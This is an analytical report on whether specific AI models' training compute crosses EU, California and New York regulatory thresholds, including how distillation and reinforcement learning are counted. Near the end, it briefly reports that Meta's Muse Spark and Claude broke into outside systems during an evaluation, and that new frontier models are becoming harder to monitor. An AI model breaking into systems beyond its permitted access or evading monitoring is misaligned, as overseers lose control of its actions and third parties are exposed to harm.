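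If o1's reasoning training used as much compute as R1's, o3's took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding that to the range for GPT-4o gives a total of 1.6 × 10^25 to 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold and below the California and New York threshold of 10^26. OpenAI may have used more compute than DeepSeek, since o1 costs more to run and is probably the larger model. But even with GPT-4o at the top of its range, o3 would reach 10^26 only if o1's reasoning training used about eight times as much compute as R1's.

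Spending at the time makes it unlikely that o3 reached the state threshold. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every company was still spending little on the training stage after pre-training, and that raising spending from, for example, $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. OpenAI would have had to spend about $100 million on this stage for o3 to reach the threshold, at the price per operation of DeepSeek-V3's training. Epoch AI also lists o3 among the models that used less than three times GPT-4's compute, or less than about 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

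In the EU, o1 and GPT-4o are legally one model if they share a pre-training run. The Commission's annex on training compute does not specify whether a provider should add together the reinforcement learning compute of several versions built from the same run. Doing so would give a larger total than any single version has. The answer matters little for OpenAI if GPT-4o was already above 10^25 FLOP, but it could decide whether a model family that starts just below that threshold crosses it.

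### GPT-4.5 and its smaller successor

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first numbered GPT model to use less than its predecessor. Earlier generations had each used around 100 times as much compute as the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pre-training, according to Transformer.

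Epoch AI's explanation is that, from about September 2024, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and cost far less because post-training was still so small. In its hypothetical example, GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. The new reasoning methods could achieve the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million.

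Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself because it lacked time. Reinforcement learning on a large model requires many slow, expensive experiments and good training problems, which take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding, and customers had expected something called GPT-5 since late 2023. On this account, OpenAI took a smaller model and gave it as much post-training as it could by the summer.

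The saving in compute applies only to the final training run. Epoch AI believes that GPT-5 took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, including experiments, because OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

Epoch AI gives no figure for GPT-5, and its figures for GPT-4.5 disagree. The list of models above 10^25 FLOP has GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, an estimate from benchmark scores. The spending analysis instead has 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days, partly on the basis of satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. With the H100's peak speed and utilisation of 30 to 50 per cent, the two ends of that range are

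40,000 × (90 × 86,400) × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.3 ≈ 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP

100,000 × (165 × 86,400) × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 7.0 × 10^26 FLOP

Nearly all of this range is above the state threshold. The middle is around 2.6 × 10^26, slightly short of the threefold margin required for a hardware estimate to be conclusive.

The hardware evidence deserves more weight than the estimate from benchmark scores, because such estimates are too low for models that perform badly for their size, as GPT-4.5 seems to have done. Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and saw this as "a big disaster". GPT-4.5 therefore probably took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, although the public evidence does not prove it.

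| Model | Public evidence on training compute (FLOP) | EU threshold | State threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1.0 × 10^25 to 6.5 × 10^25, if built on GPT-4o | Probably above | Probably below |
| o3 | Less than about 6.3 × 10^25 | Probably above | Probably below |
| o1-mini, o3-mini | 1.0 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25, if built on GPT-4o mini | Probably below | Almost certainly below |
| o4-mini | No figure; small model | Probably below | Almost certainly below |
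| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 from benchmarks; 9.2 × 10^25 to 7.0 × 10^26 from chips | Clearly above | Not settled, probably above |
| GPT-5 | Less than GPT-4.5 | Probably above | Not settled, probably below |

If the benchmark figure for GPT-4.5 is right, both models are below the state threshold, and GPT-5 is further below it. If the hardware figures are right, OpenAI may have crossed the threshold with GPT-4.5 and gone back under it with GPT-5. In both cases, GPT-5 ranks lower on the state test even though it is better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

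GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, five days after the EU's duties for new models began. If OpenAI built it on a new pre-training run, the ordinary dates apply. If the smaller model underneath was already on the EU market in another form, OpenAI could argue that GPT-5 has until August 2027 to comply, like o1 and o3.

### When reinforcement learning carries a model over 10^26

Reinforcement learning could not remain a small share of training compute for long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can increase the compute used for it tenfold every four months. At that rate, a developer that started with 1 per cent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training would use equal amounts for both after eight months. The next tenfold increase would multiply the model's total training compute by five and a half, so growth has to slow once the two stages are similar in size. In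 September 2025 Epoch AI expected this slowdown within about a year, and predicted that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5.

Growth in reinforcement learning can take a model over the state threshold without any change to its pre-training. Take a base model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training, similar to the benchmark figure for GPT-4.5:

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pre-training | Reinforcement learning (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Position against the state threshold |
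|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 × 10^24 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 34% below |
| 50% | 3 × 10^25 | 9.0 × 10^25 | 10% below |
| 100% | 6 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 20% above |

The model crosses the 10^26 FLOP threshold when reinforcement learning reaches 4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 67 per cent of pre-training compute. At the growth rate Epoch AI cites, a developer would get from 10 to 67 per cent in a little over three months. A base model at 9 × 10^25 FLOP would cross with reinforcement learning equal to 11 per cent of pre-training compute, while one at 3.8 × 10^25, the benchmark estimate for GPT-4o, would need 163 per cent.

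Whether the compute used to generate attempts is counted can change the result. If the developer in the last row trained on one attempt in four, generating the attempts would account for about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and leaving that out would reduce the total to 8.6 × 10^25, below the threshold. California and New York have no guidance on this point, but the words "computing for" reinforcement learning make the omission hard to defend.

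A model can also cross the 10^26 FLOP threshold after its release. If the developer in the middle row released its model at 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP and kept training it, the model would become a frontier model once the additional training exceeded 1 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer would then have to publish its first transparency report for the updated version, however small the improvement. Nothing would change in the EU, since the model was already far above the 10^25 threshold there.

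### A large developer with models on both sides

A company with revenue above $500 million could train one model with 2 × 10^26 operations, then release a better model that starts from a separate, smaller pre-training run and uses 6.6 × 10^25 operations in total.

The company remains a large frontier developer, so its duties under the frontier AI framework continue. Both statutes define a frontier developer as a person who "has trained" a frontier model, and neither sets a date on which that status ends. Withdrawing the larger model would therefore not change the company's status, as long as its revenue stayed high enough.

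The company doesn't have to publish a transparency report for the smaller model, which is neither a new frontier model nor a substantially modified version of an existing one. It also doesn't have to cover the model in its summaries of risks from internal use or report critical safety incidents involving it, although California encourages developers to report such incidents voluntarily. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators excluded foundation models below the compute threshold when they narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns.

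This outcome depends on the separate pre-training run. If the company had made the better model by applying more reinforcement learning to the larger one, the original 2 × 10^26 operations would count towards the new total.

Many developers publish a system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, with each major release. California and New York both accept one as the transparency report if it has the required contents. The company may well publish a system card for the smaller model too, but it can choose what to include, and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers only its frontier models. A framework that promises the same tests for every major release might close part of this gap, because a large developer has to comply with its own framework. It is uncertain whether a state could enforce that promise for a model trained with less than 10^26 operations,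 since the statutes require the framework to apply only to frontier models.

California never required a report for GPT-5's original release because it came before SB 53 took effect. The law may require reports for versions that OpenAI has released since January 2026, and New York may require them for releases from January 2027. Both of OpenAI's models exceed the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the company has the full set of systemic-risk duties for each model unless it rebuts the presumption of systemic risk.

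## Small models distilled from larger ones

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can gain much of the teacher's ability while its own training stays far below a compute threshold. None of the four laws counts the teacher's training compute toward the student's total. New York's RAISE Act originally had a clause that treated some students as frontier models, but the legislature removed it in March 2026.

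### How a student learns from a teacher

In the simplest form, a developer collects questions, has the teacher answer them, discards the bad answers and fine-tunes the student on the rest. For each answer, training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the question, yₜ is token number t of the teacher's answer and p is the probability that the student gives to that token. L is low when the student would have been likely to write the same answer itself. If the teacher is a reasoning model and its answers include the intermediate steps, the student learns those too. A developer that runs the teacher itself can also use the probabilities the teacher gave to all the other tokens, as DeepSeek did for V4. A customer of an API usually gets only the text.

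Distillation takes little compute because the larger model has already found good answers. Reinforcement learning uses much of its compute on failed attempts and often yields a single reward for an answer thousands of tokens long. In distillation, the smaller model trains only on answers worth keeping, and every token in them is a training target.

According to its technical report on R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples prepared with R1. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model then solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1. DeepSeek also trained the same base model without the R1 samples, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and that version solved only 47.0 per cent.

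If the samples averaged 10,000 tokens and DeepSeek trained the student on them three times, generating the samples took about 6 × 10^20 FLOP and training the student took about 4.7 × 10^21. The total is roughly 1 per cent of the compute used for R1's reinforcement learning.

The student still needs a good base model. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on the same samples, solved only 28.9 per cent of the problems. Both students relied on Alibaba's pre-training, which DeepSeek got for free by downloading the weights.

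### What the EU counts

The European Commission lets a provider leave out "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation", as with DeepSeek's specialists. The provider must still count "the forward passes used to generate the data, including discarded data" if the synthetic data is private. The Commission excludes the compute used to generate public synthetic data because a provider may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. It gives no reason for excluding the training of parent models, and it warns that its list of exclusions may change.

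Generating the training data seldom adds much compute. A teacher model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so generating a trillion tokens takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2 per cent of the EU threshold. The guidelines don't specify who has to run the teacher for its compute to count. On a natural reading, a company that trains on answers from a competitor's model must count the compute used to produce them, although it can only guess how large that model is.

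The legal commentary *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) states that, under the guidelines, the total for a distilled or quantised model must include the compute used to create the original. That is correct for quantised models, which store the original's parameters less precisely, and for students that start from their teacher's weights. It contradicts the Commission's exclusion when the student is trained only on the teacher's answers.

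The rules are less clear when a company distils its own model. The Commission defines a model broadly and lists distillation among the techniques that make a model's boundaries hard to draw, so it could argue that a small model such as o4-mini is a later version of its teacher and shares its status. But the better reading is that a student with its own large pre-training run has its own total. Such a run begins a separate lifecycle under the Commission's guidelines, and the exclusion for teachers would be almost pointless if every student inherited its teacher's classification.

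### When a modified model gets a new provider

The EU has a separate rule for models like DeepSeek's students, which started from other companies' models. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the result only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicator of such a change is a modification that used compute "greater than a third of the training compute of the original model". The Commission expects this only in exceptional circumstances, according to its *General FAQ*. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final guidelines, notes that the rule now explicitly applies only to outside companies.

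If a modified model stays the same size, the test is whether the modifier trained it on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For Kimi K2.5, which Cursor's Composer 2 is based on, the threshold would be about 10 trillion tokens.

If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP for an original model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. The second limit, 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, is very low, since a third of DeepSeek-V3's training compute is more than 30 times as much. Customers of a developer that keeps its training details secret can therefore become providers by making fairly modest changes.

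The new provider's documentation, copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the modification. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modified model is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the new provider must notify the Commission.

The rule leaves a gap for models just below the EU threshold. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP exceeds the threshold, but the addition is only 31 per cent of the original compute, so the company does not become a provider under the indicator. The original developer did not train the modified version, so it is unclear whether anyone has to notify the Commission.

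### Whether SB 53 reaches the teacher

California's definition does not mention distillation. In the copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the definition's only reference to another model is to "a preceding foundation model" that the developer trains further. Distillation trains the student and leaves the teacher unchanged, so the student's preceding model is whatever base model it started from, not the teacher, even though the teacher existed before the student.

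A broader argument is that a student "was trained using" all the computing power behind its training data. That could plausibly include the compute the teacher used to write the answers. If it also included the compute used to train the teacher, the total would be impossible to calculate for any model trained on recent web pages, because many of those pages contain text written by AI.

The result would be different if a developer made a small model by removing parameters from a large one and retraining what remained. The large model would then be a preceding foundation model in the ordinary sense, and its training would count.

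California's legislators knew that they were leaving smaller models out. They acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". New York now uses the same definition, and its legislature also seems to have left smaller models out knowingly, since it removed a separate clause for distilled models.

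China's rules have no compute test, so the teacher's training makes no difference there.

### New York's deleted clause

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025, defined a frontier model in two ways. The first definition covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The second covered models produced "by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" of the first kind, at a compute cost above $5 million. Compute cost meant the price of the final training run at average published cloud prices in the United States.

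At $2 per hour for an H100 chip and 40 per cent utilisation, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The clause thus set a threshold below even the EU's for models distilled from the largest ones. That threshold would have risen as computing became cheaper.

The clause covered only supervised learning, so it would probably have missed a developer that used a teacher model to grade answers during reinforcement learning. The student had to have "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the teacher and be smaller, which is hard to check when the teacher's size is secret. The clause also excluded a model distilled from another distilled model, because the teacher had to be a frontier model of the first kind.

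The Act's duties applied only to large developers, defined as companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. Any company with a frontier model of the first kind met this test, because that model alone had cost more than $100 million. A company with only distilled frontier models would have needed about twenty of them, at $5 million each, to qualify. The clause would therefore mostly have added smaller models from companies that the Act already covered.

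(Descriptions of the Act differ on the $5 million test. An earlier print of the bill from the New York State Senate had it in the definition of a large developer, and Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) still describes it that way. The signed text has it in the definition of a frontier model.)

Hochul signed the Act based on an agreement that lawmakers would amend it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the amendment was introduced on 6 January 2026 and passed the second chamber on 11 March, and she signed it on 27 March. The new definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no distillation clause or minimum cost.

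The clause may have been in force for about a week. The December text was to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after becoming law and eight days before Hochul signed the amendment. But A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* gave January 2027 as the planned effective date even before the amendment, and the amendment may have settled the date retroactively.

### R1-Distill-Qwen and gpt-oss-120b

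The largest of DeepSeek's Qwen students is R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Its base, Qwen2.5-32B, has 32.5 billion parameters, and Alibaba trained it on about 18 trillion tokens:

6 × 32.5 × 10^9 × 18 × 10^12 ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP

Training Alibaba's base model took about a third of the compute set by the EU threshold and 3.5 per cent of that set by the state threshold. DeepSeek's fine-tuning added roughly a tenth of a per cent to the base model's compute, so under the one-third rule DeepSeek did not become the provider of a new model. Alibaba remains responsible for the base model, which was on the market before August 2025, and nobody has separate EU duties for the student.

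New York's deleted clause would not have covered the distilled model either. Training R1, including the training of V3, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, 4 per cent of the threshold for a frontier model. DeepSeek's fine-tuning would have cost less than $10,000 at $2 per chip-hour, and the company had no frontier models to count towards the $100 million threshold.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a harder case because its teacher, if it had one, is unknown. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August 2025. The model has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active, and its model card reports 2.1 million H100-hours of training. At 30 to 50 per cent utilisation, that is 2.2 × 10^24 to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. OpenAI said its training methods drew on o3 and other advanced internal models, and that gpt-oss-120b nearly matched o4-mini on reasoning tests. That makes distillation plausible, but OpenAI has not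 confirmed it.

The EU would count the compute a teacher model used to generate private training data for gpt-oss-120b. But a teacher with 100 billion active parameters would have had to generate more than 30 trillion tokens to bring the total to 10^25 FLOP, so gpt-oss-120b is almost certainly below the EU threshold. Its Apache 2.0 licence should also qualify it for the open-source exemption. It is not a frontier model in California or New York, even if OpenAI's other models make the company a large frontier developer.

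Whether the deleted clause would have covered gpt-oss-120b depends on which model was its teacher. Training o3 probably took less than 10^26 FLOP, so the clause would not have covered a student of o3. Training GPT-4.5 probably took more, and at $2 per chip-hour a run of that size costs at least $140 million. If the teacher was GPT-4.5 or a larger unreleased model, its cost alone would have met the $100 million test for OpenAI, and coverage would have depended on whether the student's own cost exceeded $5 million. It would have at any price above $2.38 per chip-hour, and the large American cloud companies charged more than that in 2025.

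### Qwen and the copying allegations

The third case depends on accusations by Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with the companies it accuses. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, February 2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through network addresses and request data, and in some cases other firms had observed the same activity. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect model outputs.

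By September the alleged numbers were much larger, and Anthropic named seven companies in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Company | Exchanges with Claude alleged by Anthropic | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
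| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | No count; bought transcripts from data vendors | Not stated |
| MiniMax | No new count; ran a reseller through a shell company | Not stated |

Anthropic says that Alibaba used reasoning from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. If so, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, whose pre-training took an estimated 2.9 × 10^24 to 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, was distilled from Claude. Counting the compute used to generate Claude's outputs would add little to the model's compute total under the EU rule. Even if all 151 million exchanges with Claude had averaged 10,000 tokens and Claude had 100 billion active parameters, generating them would have taken 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3 per cent of the EU threshold.

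Claude might well have qualified as a teacher under New York's deleted clause. Anthropic has not published Claude's training compute, but Epoch AI's speculative estimate for the earlier Opus 4 was already 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The student would have cost $4 million to $6.5 million, close to the limit. Alibaba would probably still not have been covered, because its qualifying spending would have been below $100 million. It had no model above 10^26 operations, so it could count only its spending on distilled models, and even the largest Qwen3.8 model, which Anthropic does not name, would have added only $22 million to $37 million.

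| Student | Teacher | Was the teacher a frontier model? | Did the student cost over $5 million? | Did the developer spend over $100 million on frontier models? | Covered by the deleted clause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | R1 | No | No | No | No |
| gpt-oss-120b | Not disclosed | Probably not if o3, probably if GPT-4.5 | Probably | Probably, through GPT-4.5 | Only if a model like GPT-4.5 was the teacher |
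| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Claude Opus, according to Anthropic | Probably | Uncertain | Probably not | Probably not |

None of the three companies accused in February had responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. DeepSeek had addressed earlier suspicions that it distilled OpenAI's models in the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. It wrote that V3's web data contained answers from OpenAI's models, but that it had not deliberately added such answers in the final phase of pre-training.

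China's internet regulator responded to the September report over user data rather than copying. Anthropic had also accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of passing their own customers' requests to Claude. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the Cyberspace Administration summoned all seven companies, then concentrated on those two because user data may have reached Anthropic. At that point, neither company had commented and the regulator had not decided on a penalty.

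### How much distillation explains

Anthropic claimed in February that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that much of China's apparent progress depends on such extraction, and that American firms help supply the data. Their report also cites federal investigations that found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, so Anthropic is no longer the only source for the charge. But the committees also consulted American frontier developers, and evidence that a company collected outputs does not show how much those outputs improved its models.

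Measuring that would require training the same model with and without Claude's outputs, and nobody has published such a comparison for a leading Chinese model. The closest is DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen, in which 800,000 good samples added more than 25 percentage points on a mathematics test. Alibaba's alleged total is almost 190 times as large, so the quantity is easily sufficient for a similar gain.

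However, the number of exchanges is not the number of training samples. Anthropic says that most of the exchanges it attributes to Z.ai over one ten-day period were used to clean data already collected, and that other companies had Claude grade answers or help with research. Its count for Alibaba starts in May, so those exchanges cannot have improved any model finished before then.

GLM-5.3 offers the strongest circumstantial evidence. All of its improvement over GLM-5.2 came from post-training. Anthropic says that before the release, Z.ai had another American company's best model solve cybersecurity challenges and used Claude to grade the answers. GLM-5.3 improved markedly in cybersecurity, but Z.ai's own reinforcement learning could have produced part of that gain, and how much is unknown.

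Distillation is a weaker explanation for the low pre-training compute of Chinese models. DeepSeek-V3's low total comes mainly from its sparse design, which anyone can verify from the published weights. The alleged distillation campaigns mainly targeted reasoning, coding and tool use, which developers largely teach after pre-training. Training on outputs from American models probably gave some Chinese models a substantial part of those skills, but it probably explains little of the efficiency that keeps so many Chinese models below 10^25 FLOP.

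## The largest American models and what their developers have filed

The five American developers with the largest known models or the most chips are xAI, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta. They rarely publish the parameter and token counts that make it possible to tell whether Chinese open-weight models exceed the thresholds. Their leading models are almost certainly far above the EU threshold, so the missing counts hardly matter there. It is harder to tell whether a model also exceeds the state threshold, and a company's own filings can be better evidence of that than an estimate.

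### Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4

xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, is the clearest case. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 46 times the EU threshold and 4.6 times the state threshold. The estimate has the institute's best grade, although it rests on training time, the available chips and statements by xAI and its owner, Elon Musk. If it were three times too high, the true figure would be about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, still above both thresholds. Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10^26, is almost certainly above both too, although its chip-hours are partly a guess.

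Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 has a listed figure of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Epoch AI started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it thinks took between 1 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP. It assumed that the next generation was larger, and that Opus 4, as the bigger model of that generation, probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. That range includes the state threshold of 10^26, so Opus 4 could be on either side of it. Even the lower end is five times the EU threshold.

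No other model on Epoch AI's list has a figure above 10^26 FLOP, though the evidence from chips suggests that GPT-4.5 also exceeded that level. The highest figure for a Google model is 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, for Gemini 1.0 Ultra from 2023. Gemini 2.5 Pro has no figure, but Epoch AI included it because Google probably built it on a model at least as capable as Gemini 1.5 Pro and had enough chips to train at that scale.

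Other counts of models above the state threshold differ. The United States Studies Centre, a research centre in Sydney, found that thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million captured only three models, from developers such as OpenAI and xAI, which is compatible with Epoch AI's evidence. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* states that no current model reaches 10^26 and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. That can't be right, because GPT-4 was within a factor of five of the threshold in 2023 and Grok 3 passed it months before California adopted SB 53.

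### The leading models of late 2026

Epoch AI's list has no entry for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4, the newest Grok or Meta's Muse models. All of them are almost certainly above the EU threshold, because Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 probably took around 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and the American developers have far more chips than either company.

The best argument that a developer's flagship model of late 2026 exceeds the state threshold of 10^26 FLOP is the scale of earlier training. To stay below the threshold, the developer would have to use less than 22 per cent of the compute that xAI used for Grok 3 nearly two years earlier. That is unlikely, and the growth of reinforcement learning since then makes it even less likely.

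A high benchmark score doesn't prove that a model was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the state threshold. GPT-5 probably used less compute than its predecessor despite being better, and K3 came within a few months of the American frontier with perhaps a fifth of that threshold. The Muse models are the least certain, because Epoch AI has no figure above 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP for any Meta model.

| Model | Public evidence on training compute (FLOP) | EU threshold | State threshold |
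|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26, from chips and training time | Clearly above | Clearly above |
| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10^26, from partly assumed chip-hours | Clearly above | Almost certainly above |
| Claude Opus 4 | 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, by comparison with other models | Almost certainly above | Not settled |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25, from benchmarks and hardware | Clearly above | Probably below |
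| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No figure | Probably above | Not settled |
| Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4, newest Grok | No figure | Almost certainly above | Probably above |
| Muse models | No figure | Almost certainly above | Not settled |

### Frameworks and reports under SB 53

SB 53 does not require a developer to publish its compute, but only large frontier developers have to publish a frontier AI framework. A company that publishes one to comply with the statute therefore implies that it has a model above 10^26 operations or is working on one.

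Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, in addition to its older Responsible Scaling Policy. This filing is better evidence that Anthropic had reached the threshold than Epoch AI's estimate for Opus 4, because Anthropic knows how much compute it used and Epoch AI doesn't. However, a company could file as a precaution, to avoid a penalty if its own count turned out to be wrong. The filing also doesn't show which Claude model reached the threshold, because a developer can comply without naming the models that make it a frontier developer.

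The other four companies had safety frameworks before SB 53 took effect: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. These began as voluntary policies, and none depended on a model passing 10^26 operations. Having such a framework is therefore not evidence of how much compute a company's models used, unless the company also presents it as its framework under SB 53.

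A transparency report would be more useful for classifying a single model, since only frontier models need one. But California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* accepts a system card or model card instead, and developers were publishing these cards years before the law, including for models well below the state threshold.

A model card that covers assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps under the developer's framework suggests that the model is a frontier model, though a careful developer might include the same material for a smaller one. Only a statement that the card serves as the SB 53 report, or that the model is a frontier model, would confirm this, and the list of required contents includes neither.

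Lists of covered companies are no substitute for evidence about the models themselves. Brookings counts about five to eight companies under SB 53 and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft as examples. It does not name xAI, the company with the strongest public evidence of a frontier model. Brookings also claims that no model had reached 10^26 operations, which conflicts with its count because the law would then cover only companies with a training run of that size under way.

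### Who signed the EU code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has three chapters, covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. According to the Commission's August 2025 list, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon had signed the whole code, while xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had announced in July that it would not sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

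xAI's signature is good evidence that it expected to have a model with systemic risk, since the chapter it chose has no other use. A signature on the whole code is weaker evidence. Many small companies without any model near 10^25 FLOP signed all three chapters.

The code also affects how signatories release their models. Its suggested safeguards include staged access, user vetting, API-only release, monitoring for misuse and limits on publishing the weights. A legal commentary on Mondaq finds that Anthropic took this approach with Mythos, which it initially withheld from general release.

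Restricted access of this kind does not keep a model off the EU market. The Act's definition of making a model available, which Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains, has no minimum number of customers, so commercial access for one vetted company in the EU would be enough to put the model on the market.

### What the AI Office's questions reveal

In August 2026, the AI Office put extra questions to providers of models with systemic risk, so it must have had its own view of which companies those were. The Commission did not publish a full list of recipients, but Huxiu reports that the requests went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 others, and that the first requests focused on systemic risk. The AI Office therefore probably puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the stricter tier, though this does not prove that each of them received the extra questions.

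The evidence is best for OpenAI and Anthropic, because both also received questions about safety incidents. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said these requests concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Security and evaluation are among the duties that apply only to models with systemic risk. The two companies had already voluntarily disclosed documents to the AI Office, which judged them insufficient.

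According to Uuk, the Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The list of recipients is secret, so Meta and xAI may be on it even though neither has been publicly named. Huxiu reports that Meta's Muse Spark, like Claude, broke into outside systems during an evaluation, so the AI Office had a reason to question Meta too.

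The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but it is not clear that the Commission has done so. Only an entry on the Commission's website would prove that a model is on the list, since a company can receive a request without having a model with systemic risk.

For now the system depends on what providers declare. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the other signatories of an open letter to EU leaders want the EU to be able to check providers' claims about compute and test results itself. The AI Office has taken some steps in this direction. Mätzler lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool, a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models, and a lead scientific adviser for model testing. The Commission can also fine a provider that answers a request with incorrect or misleading information, so providers' confidential answers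 should be more reliable than their public statements.

### The revenue test

The revenue part of the American tests is easy to apply to the five companies. In 2026, California's test uses revenue from 2025. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, each took in well over $100 billion that year, and OpenAI and Anthropic each took in billions, so all four pass the $500 million test even without their affiliates' revenue.

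xAI is the one company for which affiliates could have decided the result. Its sales of AI services in 2025 were far smaller than OpenAI's. But xAI merged with the social network X in March 2025, and X earns more than $2 billion a year, mostly from advertising. The rocket company SpaceX, which Musk also controls, then acquired xAI in February 2026. With this revenue included, xAI is clearly a large frontier developer.

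| Developer | Evidence of a model above the state threshold | Revenue above $500 million | EU code, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Strong: Grok 3 | Yes, with affiliates | Safety chapter only |
| Anthropic | Good: its SB 53 framework | Yes | Signed in full |
| OpenAI | Fairly good: chips used for GPT-4.5 | Yes | Signed in full |
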